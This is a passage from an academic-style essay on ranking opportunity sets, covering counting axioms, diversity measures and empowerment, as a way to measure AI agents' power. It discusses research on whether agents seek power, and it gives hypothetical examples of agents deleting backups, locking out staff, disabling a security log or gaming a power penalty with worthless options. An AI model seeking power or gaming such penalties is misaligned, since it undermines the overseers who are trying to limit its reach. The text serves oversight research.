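# Ranking Menus of Options as a Basis for Measuring the Power of AI Agents

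## Menus, agents and what a measure of power is for

A menu, which economists also call an opportunity set, is a set of options from which an agent can choose exactly one. Economists have long studied how to rank menus by the freedom, flexibility or prospects they give a person. Artificial intelligence researchers face much the same problem when they try to measure an AI system's power, meaning roughly what it could bring about, often before anyone can say what its goals are. What an agent could bring about depends on the options it can choose from, so a rule for ranking menus is also a candidate measure of power. Many such rules exist, and economists have worked out which of them follow from which axioms, the general conditions that a ranking has to meet.

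Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, starts with a finite set X of all conceivable options. A menu is any nonempty subset of X. A menu ranking is a relation that places menu M at least as high as menu N when M offers at least as much freedom as N. The relation must be transitive, so if M ranks at least as high as N, and N at least as high as a third menu, then M ranks at least as high as the third. It need not be complete, so some pairs of menus may be unranked.

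A menu lists what an agent can choose, but not why other options are missing. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) give the example of two people who cannot have a career in football, one because of a physical handicap and the other because the state bans black players. Their menus can be identical, though the second loss of freedom seems worse. Foster distinguishes the opportunities a person has from the process behind the choice, using the example of Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Society may have already ruled out engineering for her, or an official may have made the choice for her. Likewise, an AI agent that cannot make payments because nobody built the tool has the same menu as one blocked by a permission setting, but changing that one setting would enlarge the second agent's menu.

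### From actions to lotteries

Most formal work on AI agents describes them with a Markov decision process. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains the idea with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. At each step the robot is in some state, here a high or low battery, and takes an action. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, go to recharge. Transition probabilities govern which state comes next. For instance, a search on a low battery may leave the battery low or run it flat. Each step also brings a reward, a number that represents how well things are going. The robot gets one for each can and minus three if somebody has to rescue it. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The robot has two available actions when its battery is high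 and three when it is low, so it has six policies that involve no randomising.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a can two steps away is worth 0.81 of a can now.

Developers use the same vocabulary for agents built on large language models. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on one model family, the state is the content of the model's context window, which includes the task, the earlier conversation and whatever its tools have returned. An action is one completion, which may contain reasoning, a request to use a tool, or a message to a sub-agent. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of an ordinary office task, scheduling events through a calendar program. However, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li,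 Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an agent receives only observations of its environment, not the true state, so its policy has to work from the history of what it has seen and done.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of convention. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, which for a robot includes its own motors. The MiniMax report likewise counts the tools and the surrounding program that runs the model as part of the environment. A menu therefore belongs to a model in a particular setting, and two copies of the same model with different tools have different menus.

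An agent can rarely pick an outcome directly. It picks a policy, and the outcome also depends on chance. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. Each strategy, or policy for the tree, yields a lottery, which is a probability distribution over those outcomes. The agent's menu is the set of these lotteries.

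Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low battery and one decision left. Recharging gives a full battery for certain, and waiting gives a low battery for certain. Searching gives a lottery with an 80% chance of a low battery and a 20% chance of a flat one. If the robot can toss a fair coin to choose between recharging and searching, it can also have a lottery with a 50% chance of full, 40% of low and 10% of flat. Coins with different biases give other mixtures, so the three actions produce infinitely many lotteries. The size of a menu therefore depends on how one describes it.

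An agent's menu of lotteries also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose an agent has a report to deliver to a client who reads only one of two folders, and the agent has no idea which. Saving the report in either folder gives an even chance that the client reads it, so the agent's menu holds a single lottery. If the agent can first look up which folder the client reads, it can ensure that the client reads the report, ensure that the client doesn't, or ignore what it found and keep the even chance. Tarsney makes the general point that free information never removes a lottery from the menu, because the agent can always act as if it had learned nothing.

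Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, build menus differently because their agents act forever and collect rewards along the way. Each policy gives a visit distribution, which lists how much time the agent spends in each state, with later visits discounted. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 might be able either to stay put or to shuttle to a neighbouring state and back. Staying puts a weight of 10 on the home state, while shuttling puts about 5.3 on the home state and 4.7 on the neighbour. A policy's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its weight. Dividing the weights by their total of 10 turns each list into a lottery over states, so this menu is also a set of lotteries. In both constructions, an agent that has been permanently shut down or destroyed has a menu with one entry.

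### Power, freedom of choice and option value

Political theorists have argued for decades about what power is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sorts much of the dispute into two camps. Thomas Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to get some future good. This is power to do something, a capacity that, as Steven Lukes later stressed, may never be used. Max Weber and Robert Dahl meant power over people, which A has over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would otherwise not do.

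A menu describes an agent's power to do things, since it includes everything the agent could choose, whether or not the agent ever chooses it. Theorists disagree about whether power over others is a special case of this. Some treat it as one capacity among many, the capacity to impose one's will, while others think the two concepts are fundamentally different. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues instead that they are two aspects of a single concept of social power. Whether a menu-based measure captures power over others depends largely on how finely the outcomes describe other people. For example, if an agent can lock out an accountant by changing a password, recording the outcome only as "password changed" omits the agent's power over the accountant, which "password changed and the accountant locked out" would include.

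A menu with one option offers no freedom of choice, however momentous that option is. An automatic sluice that can only open may flood a valley, but it has no choice. Tarsney's account treats power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. The sluice has no power in this sense either, because it cannot make the flood more or less likely. Power and freedom of choice differ more clearly in large menus, where an agent may have a hundred nearly identical options to choose from but be able to change very little.

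Option value is how much keeping options open is worth to someone. It requires that the person have preferences and be somewhat uncertain about them. If Jill is sure to choose engineering, the other careers on her list add no value on the traditional economic view. If she is undecided between engineering and teaching, having both available is worth more to her than having either alone. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, represents people who rank menus in this way as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes.

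These ideas are easily confused because more of one often brings more of another. Gustafsson, in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (2020), calls it fairly uncontroversial that freedom of choice helps people get better outcomes, but controversial that it has value in itself. Martin van Hees and Marcel Wissenburg, in *Freedom and Opportunity* (1999), argue that rival measures of opportunity mostly reflect different moral standards for the quality of the options, and that theorists should settle what freedom means separately from how valuable a menu is. That advice suits the study of AI agents particularly well, because one can care a great deal about how much an agent could do without thinking that its freedom has any value.

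### Six ways to rank three menus

Barberà and colleagues show that when x is better than y, six rankings of the menus {x}, {y} and {x, y} are defensible. In the table, ≻ means "ranks above" and ~ means "ranks level with".

| Ranking | A reading that supports it |
|---|---|
| {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y} | Chance picks from the set, and the judge goes by expected utility |
| {x} ≻ {x, y} ~ {y} | Chance picks, and the judge looks only at the worst case |
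| {x} ~ {x, y} ≻ {y} | The agent picks, and only the final result matters |
| {x, y} ≻ {x} ≻ {y} | The agent picks, and also values having a choice, or may change its mind later |
| {x} ≻ {y} ≻ {x, y} | Both items come together, and both are unwelcome |
| {x, y} ≻ {x} ~ {y} | The agent picks, and only freedom of choice counts |

Several of these rankings can be justified in more than one way. For example, an extreme optimist facing a random draw would also rank {x} level with {x, y}. In every reading where the agent chooses, adding an option never lowers a menu's rank, which economists call monotonicity. An extra option can lower the rank when chance picks or when both items arrive together.

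The chance readings are relevant to AI agents because, although an agent chooses from its own menu, the person who ranks the menu is often somebody else. An overseer who cannot tell what an agent will do is like someone waiting for a random draw, and may sensibly prefer that the agent have {save the report} rather than {save the report, delete the backups}. The second menu gives the agent more power, and the overseer likes it less for that reason. A cautious overseer, who judges a menu by its worst option, likes it no better than {delete the backups}. So a ranking by power and a ranking by safety can order the same menus in opposite ways without either being mistaken.

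### Three uses for a measure

What a ranking is for should therefore settle which axioms it has to meet. For AI agents, three uses matter most.

One use of a measure of power is to describe an agent's position, for instance before and after a company gives it a new tool. A description can leave some pairs of menus unranked, because "neither gives more power" may be the correct finding. There is also a case for ignoring the agent's own wishes, since a prisoner who likes the cell still lacks the power to leave it.

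Tarsney wants to predict whether agents with unknown goals will tend to seek power, and for that purpose a ranking is good if agents usually choose the menus it places higher. An option that no agent would ever want adds nothing to a menu here, though it may matter when the purpose is description. If the agent's goal is known, only the best option counts, as in the table's third ranking. If nobody knows whether the agent prefers x or y, and each is equally likely, then {x} and {y} are equally attractive on average, and {x, y} is more attractive than either. This is the same ranking that pure freedom of choice gives, but it doesn't require giving choice itself any value.

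The third use is to subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when its actions change what it or others can reach. The penalty has to be a number, so the measure can't leave any pair of menus unranked. The agent will also be optimising against the measure. If the measure counts options, an agent can offset the destruction of an important one by creating a few worthless ones. A rule that works well enough in an evaluator's report can therefore fail badly once it is part of the agent's objective.

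### An office agent

Consider a language-model agent that works for a company and has, on a given afternoon, one of three menus.

- Menu A is {do nothing}.
- Menu B is {do nothing, save a report in folder 1, save it in folder 2, and so on up to folder 10}, which makes 11 options.
- Menu C is {do nothing, pay an invoice, change a password}, which makes 3.

To keep things simple, every option succeeds for certain, the agent takes exactly one, and it does not randomise. Nothing that happens afterwards counts.

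Menus B and C both contain menu A's only option and add others, so any ranking on which adding options never lowers a menu's rank will put A no higher than B or C. This argument doesn't settle how B and C compare, since neither contains the other. B offers far more options, but C includes options that affect the company's money and somebody's access to an account, and its options differ from one another in ways that most people would care about.

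Even the figures 11 and 3 depend on how we describe actions. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one level to another. The same problem arises for the office agent. B has two options if we describe it as "save the report or don't", and C has thousands if the agent can set the payment to the cent. Counting options therefore doesn't settle which menu gives the agent more power.

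## Counting options

The office agent's menu A ranks no higher than B or C because both of them contain A's only option. This follows from a rule called set inclusion, which ranks one menu at least as high as another when the first contains every option in the second. Hardly anyone objects to the rule when the agent does the choosing, but it seldom applies. The agent's three menus include 13 different options, which can form 8,191 different menus. One menu contains the other in fewer than 5% of the pairs of these menus. Set inclusion leaves the remaining pairs unranked, including B and C.

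Counting options can compare any two menus. The menu with more options ranks higher, and menus of the same size rank equally. This never contradicts set inclusion, since a menu that contains another has at least as many options, but it seems a crude way to compare menus when neither contains the other. Foster calls the incompleteness of set inclusion "severe" and the arbitrariness of counting "profound".

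Counting options is harder to dismiss than a rule of thumb because Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three fairly modest axioms must rank menus by the number of options they contain.

### The three axioms

The theorem concerns transitive menu rankings that satisfy these conditions:

- Anonymity, in its simple form: all one-option menus rank level.
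- Strict monotonicity, from one option to two: {x, y} always ranks above {x}.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, leaves their order unchanged.

Simple anonymity is based on the idea that an agent with only one option has no choice, whatever that option is. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed the same axiom nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu, calling it the "principle of no choice". According to Barberà and colleagues, Pattanaik and Xu did not know of their work.

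Counting is the only ranking that satisfies all three conditions, although each one looks mild. Two of them cover only menus with one or two options, and none requires every pair of menus to be comparable. Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle" in their summary, and they did not offer the uniqueness result as a recommendation.

### Why only counting satisfies them

Foster gives a short proof, and its main idea is to exchange options one at a time.

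By simple anonymity, the menus {save a report} and {pay an invoice} rank equally. By independence, they still rank equally after "do nothing" is added to both. The same holds as more shared options are added, so replacing one option in a menu with another from outside it never changes the menu's rank. A series of these replacements can turn any menu into any other menu of the same size. By transitivity, all menus of the same size therefore rank equally, which is the full form of anonymity.

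Strict monotonicity ranks {x, y} above {x}. Independence works in both directions, so it preserves strict rankings as well as ties. Adding z to both menus therefore leaves {x, y, z} ranked above {x, z}. Repeating this step shows that adding an option to a menu of any size raises its rank.

Suppose menu M has more options than menu N. Let K be a menu made up of as many of M's options as N has. K ranks equally with N because they are the same size, and M ranks above K because M has extra options, so M ranks above N. Every pair of menus is therefore ranked, and the axioms produce a complete ranking even though none of them requires one.

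The office agent's menu B contains the smaller menu {do nothing, folder 1, folder 2}. Replacing folder 1 with the invoice and folder 2 with the password turns this smaller menu into menu C without changing its rank. B has eight more folders than the smaller menu, so B ranks above C.

### Weakening the axioms one at a time

Strict monotonicity is an obvious axiom to question, because it makes even a useless second option raise a menu's rank. Foster shows that if we require only that a second option never lower the rank, the axioms allow just one more ranking, total indifference, which ranks all menus equally. Anonymity ranks all one-option menus equally and all two-option menus equally. If a second option raises the rank in one case, it therefore does so in every case, and the result is counting. If it never does, independence extends the tie to menus of every size. Without any monotonicity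 axiom, a reversed count would also satisfy the other two axioms. That ranking might suit an overseer who wants agents to have as few options as possible, but it hardly measures power.

Independence has two halves. The first says that adding the same option to two menus should not reverse their order or make them incomparable, and Foster regards only this half as basic to the idea of freedom. The second half, about removing shared options, is more doubtful. An evaluator might rank {pay an invoice} above {save a report} but rank the two menus equally once both also include taking control of the company's whole network. Removing the network option would then make the equally ranked menus unequal.

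If we keep only the adding half of independence, together with weak monotonicity and anonymity, the remaining rankings count options up to some cap k. With a cap of 3, a second and a third option each raise a menu's rank, but a fourth does not. This violates the removing half of independence, because a menu of three options and a menu of four rank equally, but removing a shared option from each leaves menus of two and three, which rank differently.

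| Monotonicity | Independence | Rankings that remain, given anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Both halves | Counting |
| Weak | Both halves | Counting and total indifference |
| Strict | Adding only | Counts capped at any k of 2 or more |
| Weak | Adding only | Counts capped at any k, including 1, which is total indifference |

A cap of 1 ranks the office agent's three menus equally. A cap of 2 or 3 ties B and C, with A below them, and any higher cap puts B above C. Weakening these two axioms can therefore produce a tie between B and C, but it can't put C above B, the order most people would expect.

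Dropping anonymity has a much larger effect. A weighted count, which gives each option a positive weight and scores each menu by the total weight of its options, satisfies strict monotonicity and both halves of independence, whatever the weights are. If "do nothing" and each save have a weight of 1, and the payment and the password change have a weight of 10 each, C beats B by 21 to 11. If those two weights are 2 instead of 10, B beats C by 11 to 5. The other two axioms therefore allow either order at full strength, but even their weakened versions exclude one of the orders once anonymity is added. This is why Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom behind the theorem.

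The weights have to come from somewhere other than these axioms. Barberà and colleagues describe a theorem by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy that derives weighted counts in a different setting, where several people share scarce options. Suppose that extra options always increase a person's freedom, and that merely reallocating options among people cannot increase everyone's freedom at once. Any complete ranking that meets both conditions, and is the same for everybody, is a weighted count for some set of weights. The theorem is a reason to expect weights to exist, but it doesn't help much in choosing them.

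### Hopping home and walking home

The economist Amartya Sen objects to anonymity with an example in which one menu allows him only to hop home on one leg and another allows him only to walk. Each menu has one option, so anonymity ranks them equally. Sen calls it absurd that they should count as giving the same effective freedom to someone who would much rather walk. A similar objection applies to strict monotonicity, because permission to hop adds nothing useful for a person who can already walk. Sen proposes taking the person's preferences into account in the ranking.

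A defender of counting can reply that this changes the question from how many ways home there are to how good they are. Van Hees and Wissenburg recommend keeping the two separate. Barberà and colleagues note that, in ordinary language, one can say both that a menu offers more freedom and that the extra freedom has no value. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey of the field, accordingly treats counting as a ranking of freedom's extent and deals with its usefulness separately. On this reading, the hopper is worse off than the walker, but neither has any choice.

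Many people seem to distinguish how much freedom of choice a menu gives from how good its options are. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare two patients whose insurance plans offered different hospitals. Each hospital had percentage ratings for staff and comfort. In one comparison, the first patient could choose among three mediocre hospitals and the second had only one, which was better than all three on both ratings. About 69% said that the first patient had more freedom of choice, while about 73% said that the second had the better plan. In another, 55% said that adding a very bad hospital, rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort, to a list of two good ones increased freedom of choice.

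Anonymity got weaker support. When one patient's only hospital scored 80% on both ratings and the other patient's scored 60%, 55% of respondents thought the patients equally free, but 42% thought the one with the better hospital had more freedom. The question about the better plan always came last, after respondents had judged freedom and picked the best hospital, and this order may have encouraged them to keep the judgements separate. A bad hospital also harms only the person who chooses it, so these answers are weak evidence of how people would count options that endanger others.

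### Carter's defence of measuring extent

The political philosopher Ian Carter has long argued that we have reason to care about the extent of people's freedom, as distinct from its worth. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter (2021) holds that freedom has what he calls non-specific value, meaning that it is valuable as such, apart from the value of the particular things a person is free to do. If that is right, it matters how much freedom people have overall, and a measure of the amount should not depend on how good their options are.

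A measure that assigns more freedom to people with better options fails this test, in Carter's view, because it is really a measure of how valuable the options are. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka noticed the same problem, but argued that if we can learn everything worth knowing about someone's overall freedom from the values of specific freedoms, we can stop talking about overall freedom. Carter agrees that this follows for measures based on value, and concludes that we should use a measure with no evaluative terms.

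This supports the reply to Sen but not anonymity. Carter points out that leaving values out and counting options are logically independent, and does not favour simple counting. Carter instead proposes considering which actions a person could perform in combination without anyone preventing them, taking account of probabilities and measuring the actions' physical dimensions. Two options can differ in physical extent regardless of which is better, so a measure can give them different weights without relying on values.

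Carter (2004) also thinks that the three axioms conflate different ideas. In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, he argues that a person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain more of one without gaining more of the other. Sen's walker, who is free to walk home but has no choice about how to get there, seems to be an example. Simple anonymity is then plausible as a claim about choice but much less so as a claim about freedom.

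Gustafsson disputes Carter's premise and argues that five plausible conditions on the intrinsic value of freedom of choice lead to a paradox. An evaluator of AI agents does not need to take a side in this dispute, because measuring an agent's freedom does not require valuing it.

### Harmless and dangerous options

The count ranks menu B above menu C, 11 to 3, because of full anonymity. The proof depends on replacing one folder with an invoice and another with a password without changing the ranking. Full anonymity follows from simple anonymity and independence, which raises the question of which of the two is at fault.

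Simple anonymity is easier to defend for power than Sen's example suggests. Like the sluice that can only open, an agent that can only save a report has no power. Neither does an agent that can only change a password, however dangerous that change may be.

If we add "do nothing" to both menus, one agent can now decide whether a report gets saved, and the other whether an employee can log in. Independence implies that the two menus still rank equally. Anyone who thinks of power as the ability to make a difference has a reason to reject this inference, even though it uses only the part of independence about adding options, which Foster treats as uncontroversial. Someone who agrees with Sen will reject simple anonymity instead. Both responses require rejecting full anonymity.

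Counting options is reasonable only when an evaluator knows nothing about them except how many there are. Foster suggests reading the theorem as an answer to how to measure freedom with unrealistically little information. An evaluator might know that one agent can call 11 functions and another can call 3, but not what any of the functions does. The evaluator then has no basis for treating the options differently, and a count is about the best measure available. This reasoning does not apply to a company that knows that one function saves files and another moves money.

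Counting is still tempting in practice because permissions are easy to list. Hillel Steiner's index of freedom, which Barberà and colleagues describe, divides the number of actions a person is free to take by the number on a given list. On the list of 13 options, menu B scores 85% and menu C scores 23%. A security audit that reported the share of permissions each agent holds would rank the two agents in the same order. If the company then replaced the password option in menu C with two folders, the count would rise from 3 to 4, but few people would say the agent had become more powerful.

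Counting options also ignores how often an agent picks the wrong one and how much harm that does. Foster cites Walter Bossert's observation that the theorem assumes complete control, so nobody ever ends up with an undesirable option unintentionally. Language-model agents do make mistakes. If the office agent picks the wrong option once in a hundred times, it may put a report in the wrong folder when using menu B, but pay an invoice that nobody approved when using menu C.

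Options can be weighted instead of counted without using the agent's preferences. The weights could be the number of accounts, files or euros each option affects, which would keep the measure value-free in Carter's sense. But such weights may track danger poorly. Deleting a million temporary files changes far more than resetting one administrator's password, but is probably much less serious. To weight options by danger, somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how bad it is, so the measure is no longer value-free.

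Counting also cannot rank B and C if the agent can randomise, since each menu then contains infinitely many lotteries. Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Xu later proposed axioms for infinite menus, and that ranking menus by volume satisfies them. But volume ranks B and C as equal. The lotteries over all 13 options fill a 12-dimensional space, and B's lotteries take up only 10 of those dimensions and C's only 2, so both have zero volume, just as a flat sheet does in three-dimensional space.

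Even with well-chosen weights, a weighted count does not account for how similar the options are to each other. Ten of menu B's options are nearly the same act, but the count adds the same amount for the tenth folder whether or not the other nine are already there.

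## Counting only options that differ

Pattanaik and Xu themselves pointed out the problem with near-duplicates. Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only in a blue car. Under simple anonymity, their menus rank equally. If both travellers can now also use a red car, independence implies that {train, red car} still ranks equally with {blue car, red car}, although the second traveller has gained little more than a choice of colour. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) reports that Pattanaik and Xu suggested dropping independence because it ignores how an added option compares with those already on the menu.

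Several economists have tried to repair counting in this way. Their rules require information about how alike the options are, which somebody has to supply. Van Hees notes, however, that Carter argues against letting the diversity of a person's options affect how free the person is.

### Grouping similar options

Pattanaik and Xu proposed their own fix in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000). Someone first decides which pairs of options are similar. We then divide each menu into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another, and rank menus by the number of groups. The two cars form one group, so {blue car, red car} scores 1, while {train, red car} and the menu with all three options both score 2.

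Two options can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. Suppose an assistant can book a meeting at 9, 10 or 11 o'clock, and times no more than an hour apart count as similar. Then 9 is similar to 10 and 10 to 11, but 9 is not similar to 11. If all the times in a group must be similar to each other, the menu {9, 11} needs two groups, and adding 10 o'clock doesn't change that.

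In *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) prove that only this rule satisfies three axioms. The first is simple anonymity. The second says that if all the options in a menu are similar to each other, adding an option similar to all of them leaves the menu's rank unchanged, while adding one that differs from at least one of them raises it. The third says that merging higher-ranked menus should give a higher-ranked result, but it applies only where the merger increases the minimum number of groups. Because the third axiom already mentions the quantity that the rule counts, the theorem supports the rule less strongly than Pattanaik and Xu's earlier theorem supports plain counting.

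Bossert and colleagues think similarity should rest on objective judgement or social norms, not on the chooser's opinion. For example, one could decide whether two political parties are similar by comparing their policies on tax, education and defence. Somebody would have to judge all 78 pairs of the 13 options on the office agent's menus in this way.

Van Hees objects that two levels of similarity are too few. A blue train is much more like a red bus than like red wine, but {blue train, red bus} and {blue train, red wine} both score 2 if neither pair counts as similar. When no two options count as similar, the rule reduces to counting the options.

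### Looking at the extremes

In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) proposes comparing menus by the range they cover. Each option is a point in a space whose dimensions are measurable features, such as price and travel time. The larger a menu's convex hull, the more freedom the menu offers. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the menu's points. On a single scale, it is the stretch from the lowest option to the highest. Two cars with almost the same price and speed lie close together, so a menu of both cars covers a shorter stretch than a menu of one car and the train.

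Under the range criterion, options between the extremes add no freedom. Van Hees imagines opinions on a left-right scale and compares a society that permits only the two extremes with one that also permits many positions in between. The criterion assigns both the same freedom of speech. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this, arguing that the most extreme opinions a society permits are the main factors in freedom of speech. But as van Hees points out, a country that bans only the extreme right would then have less freedom of speech than one that bans everything except the extremes.

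Applying the range criterion requires choosing the dimensions and placing every option on them. This is easy for prices and travel times, but it is much less clear which scale could include both "save a report" and "change a password".

In *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, Bervoets and Gravel (2006) use only a ranking of pairs of options from most to least dissimilar, with no numerical measure of dissimilarity. They say biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but not that the difference is exactly twice as large. Their rule, the maxi-max criterion, ranks each menu by its most dissimilar pair.

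Bervoets and Gravel rank menus by their most dissimilar pair of options. In their example, a person can walk, cycle, drive or take the train, and walking is most dissimilar to taking the train. The menu {walk, train} therefore ranks level with the menu of all four, and above {cycle, drive, train}. Bervoets and Gravel find the tie somewhat counterintuitive and admit that the rule gives the two most dissimilar options a kind of veto. Breaking ties by the second most dissimilar pair, and so on, puts the full menu above {walk, train}, but {walk, train} still ranks above {cycle, drive, train}.

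Three axioms together imply this result. Monotonicity seems mild, as does the requirement that two-option menus be ranked by how dissimilar their options are. Under the third axiom, a menu that ranks at least as high as menus B and C combined, B and D combined, and C and D combined must also rank at least as high as B, C and D combined. For example, {walk, train} ranks at least as high as each of {walk, train}, {walk, drive} and {drive, train}, so it must rank at least as high as {walk, drive, train}. Repeating the step shows that it also ranks at least as high as the menu with cycling added. Anyone who thinks several moderate differences can outweigh one large difference should reject the third axiom.

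### Adding up differences

To weigh many small differences against a few large ones, we need numbers. The obvious measure is the sum of the distances between all pairs of options, but van Hees shows that it can reward near-duplicates. If two options are at 0 and 10 on a line, the sum is 10. Adding a third option at 5 raises the sum to 20, but instead adding a near-copy of the first option, at −0.1, raises it to 20.2.

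In *On Diversity*, Weitzman builds up the value of a collection step by step from the distances between its members. In the simplest version, each new option adds its distance from the nearest option already there. Suppose a red car and a blue car are 1 apart and each is 10 from a train. If we start with the red car, the blue car adds 1 and the train adds 10, for a total of 11. Starting with the train also gives 11.

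The total often depends on the order in which options are added. Suppose each new option adds its distance from the nearest one already included. With options at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, adding them from left to right gives 1 + 1 = 2, but adding the middle one last gives 2 + 1 = 3. Nehring and Puppe explain in their survey chapter *Diversity* that Weitzman showed the total is the same in every order only if the two largest distances among any three options are equal. Distances in an evolutionary tree have this property, but many other distances do not.

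Weitzman also proposed a more general measure, and Bossert and colleagues describe an explicit way to calculate it. Each step adds the distance between the two closest options to a total, then removes whichever of the two has the closer next-nearest neighbour. In their example, x and z are 1 apart, y and z are 3 apart, z and w are 4 apart, and the other three pairs are 2 apart. Option x is removed first, adding 1, and then y is removed, adding 2. The remaining options, z and w, add 4, so the total is 7.

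The distances have to be meaningful as ratios, so that we can say one pair is twice as far apart as another. Nehring and Puppe also object that, under Weitzman's general measure, an option can add more to a large collection than to a smaller one inside it. One would expect an option to add less as a collection grows, because more of what it offers is already there.

Van Hees proves that keeping the original axioms and adjusting independence for distance fails if we measure an option's distance from a menu as its distance from the nearest option in that menu. Under the adjusted axiom, adding the same option to two equally ranked menus favours the menu further from that option. If one menu already ranks higher, it stays higher after the addition unless the new option is closer to it than to the other menu.

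- The menus {1} and {4} rank equally. Adding 3 o'clock, which is further from 1 than from 4, puts {1, 3} above {3, 4}. Adding 2 o'clock, which is an hour from the nearest option in each, then puts {1, 2, 3} above {2, 3, 4}.
- Adding 2 o'clock first puts {2, 4} above {1, 2}, and adding 3 o'clock then puts {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}.

These conclusions contradict each other. Van Hees also tries using the distance to the furthest option, the average distance, the sum of the distances and some mixtures of these, and finds that each conflicts with some set of similar conditions. Weitzman's measure avoids the contradiction because it meets only a weaker independence condition.

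Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from attributes instead of distances. Each attribute has a weight that is zero or positive, and the value of a menu M is

v(M) = the sum of the weights of all attributes that at least one option in M has.

Suppose "car" and "train" each have a weight of 5, and "red" and "blue" each have a weight of 1. Then {blue car, red car} scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, because "car" counts only once, and {train, red car} scores 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. An added option contributes only the attributes that the menu lacks, so it never adds more to a large menu than to a smaller menu contained in it, and a tenth folder can add less than the first.

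Attributes can also capture differences between menus that pairwise distances do not. Nehring and Puppe give an example with points on a four-dimensional cube, which we can read as settings of four switches. Suppose one agent can choose among the settings 0000, 0011, 1010 and 0110, and another among 0000, 0011, 1010 and 1001. In both menus, every two settings differ in exactly two switches, so any measure based only on pairwise distances gives the menus the same score. But the first agent can turn each switch on or off, while the second can never turn on the second switch. If turning on that switch disables the security log, an evaluator would want a measure that distinguishes the two agents.

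This flexibility can require many weights. Any nonempty group of options could share an attribute that no other option has, so n options allow up to 2ⁿ − 1 attributes, each with its own weight. With 13 options that is 8,191 weights, so in practice the analyst has to assume that most of them are zero.

| Rule | How it scores a menu | What somebody must supply for 13 options |
|---|---|---|
| Pattanaik and Xu's groups | Fewest groups of mutually similar options | 78 yes-or-no judgements |
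| Klemisch-Ahlert's range | Size of the convex hull | The dimensions, and 13 positions on each |
| Bervoets and Gravel's maxi-max | Most dissimilar pair | A ranking of 78 pairs |
| Weitzman's diversity | Distances recorded as options are removed | 78 distances |
| Nehring and Puppe's attributes | Total weight of the attributes present | Up to 8,191 weights |

For an AI agent, the evaluator or the company that deploys the agent will usually judge which options are alike. Writing about conservation in *What to preserve*, Weitzman says that the problem of how best to preserve diversity is ill defined until somebody specifies how to value it. Evaluators face the same difficulty, and two evaluators who disagree about which options are alike can rank the same menus differently.

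### Empowerment as a count of effects

Another approach is to compare actions by their effects in the environment and treat those with the same effects as duplicates. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in *Empowerment* in 2005. They treat an agent's action as a message and what the agent senses afterwards as the signal received. The more information the signal could carry about the action, the more empowerment the agent has.

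To make this exact, let p(a) be the probability that the agent picks action a, and let p(s|a) be the probability that action a leads to the later state s. The mutual information between action and state is

I(A;S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)],

where p(s) is the overall probability of s and the sum runs over all actions and states. It is the number of bits that observing the state reveals about the action, on average. This number depends on how often the agent picks each action. Channel capacity is the highest value it can reach under any choice of the probabilities p(a), and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to later states. It therefore describes what the agent could do, whatever it is likely to do. To look several steps ahead, we replace single actions with sequences of actions.

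Mutual information also equals the uncertainty about the state minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. If each action has only one possible outcome, no uncertainty remains. Empowerment is then the greatest possible uncertainty about the state, which occurs when all the reachable states are equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show, in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, that this is log₂ n bits for n reachable states. If each action leads to a different outcome, an agent therefore has 0 bits of empowerment with one action, 1 bit with two and 3 bits with eight.

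Duplicate actions don't increase an agent's empowerment. If we describe outcomes only by the means of transport, a traveller with a red car, a blue car and a train ticket can reach two states and has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as without the blue car. When outcomes are certain, ranking agents by empowerment gives the same order as ranking them by the number of distinct outcomes they can reach. Like ranking by Pattanaik and Xu's groups, this satisfies simple anonymity, since any agent with a single action has 0 bits, but violates independence.

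Empowerment also remains useful when the agent can randomise. Randomising gave the office agent infinitely many lotteries, which made counting them useless. A coin toss between two actions is a new lottery, but it cannot raise the channel's capacity, because the state would carry at least as much information about the agent's choice if the agent chose the two actions directly with the same frequencies.

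### A payment that sometimes fails

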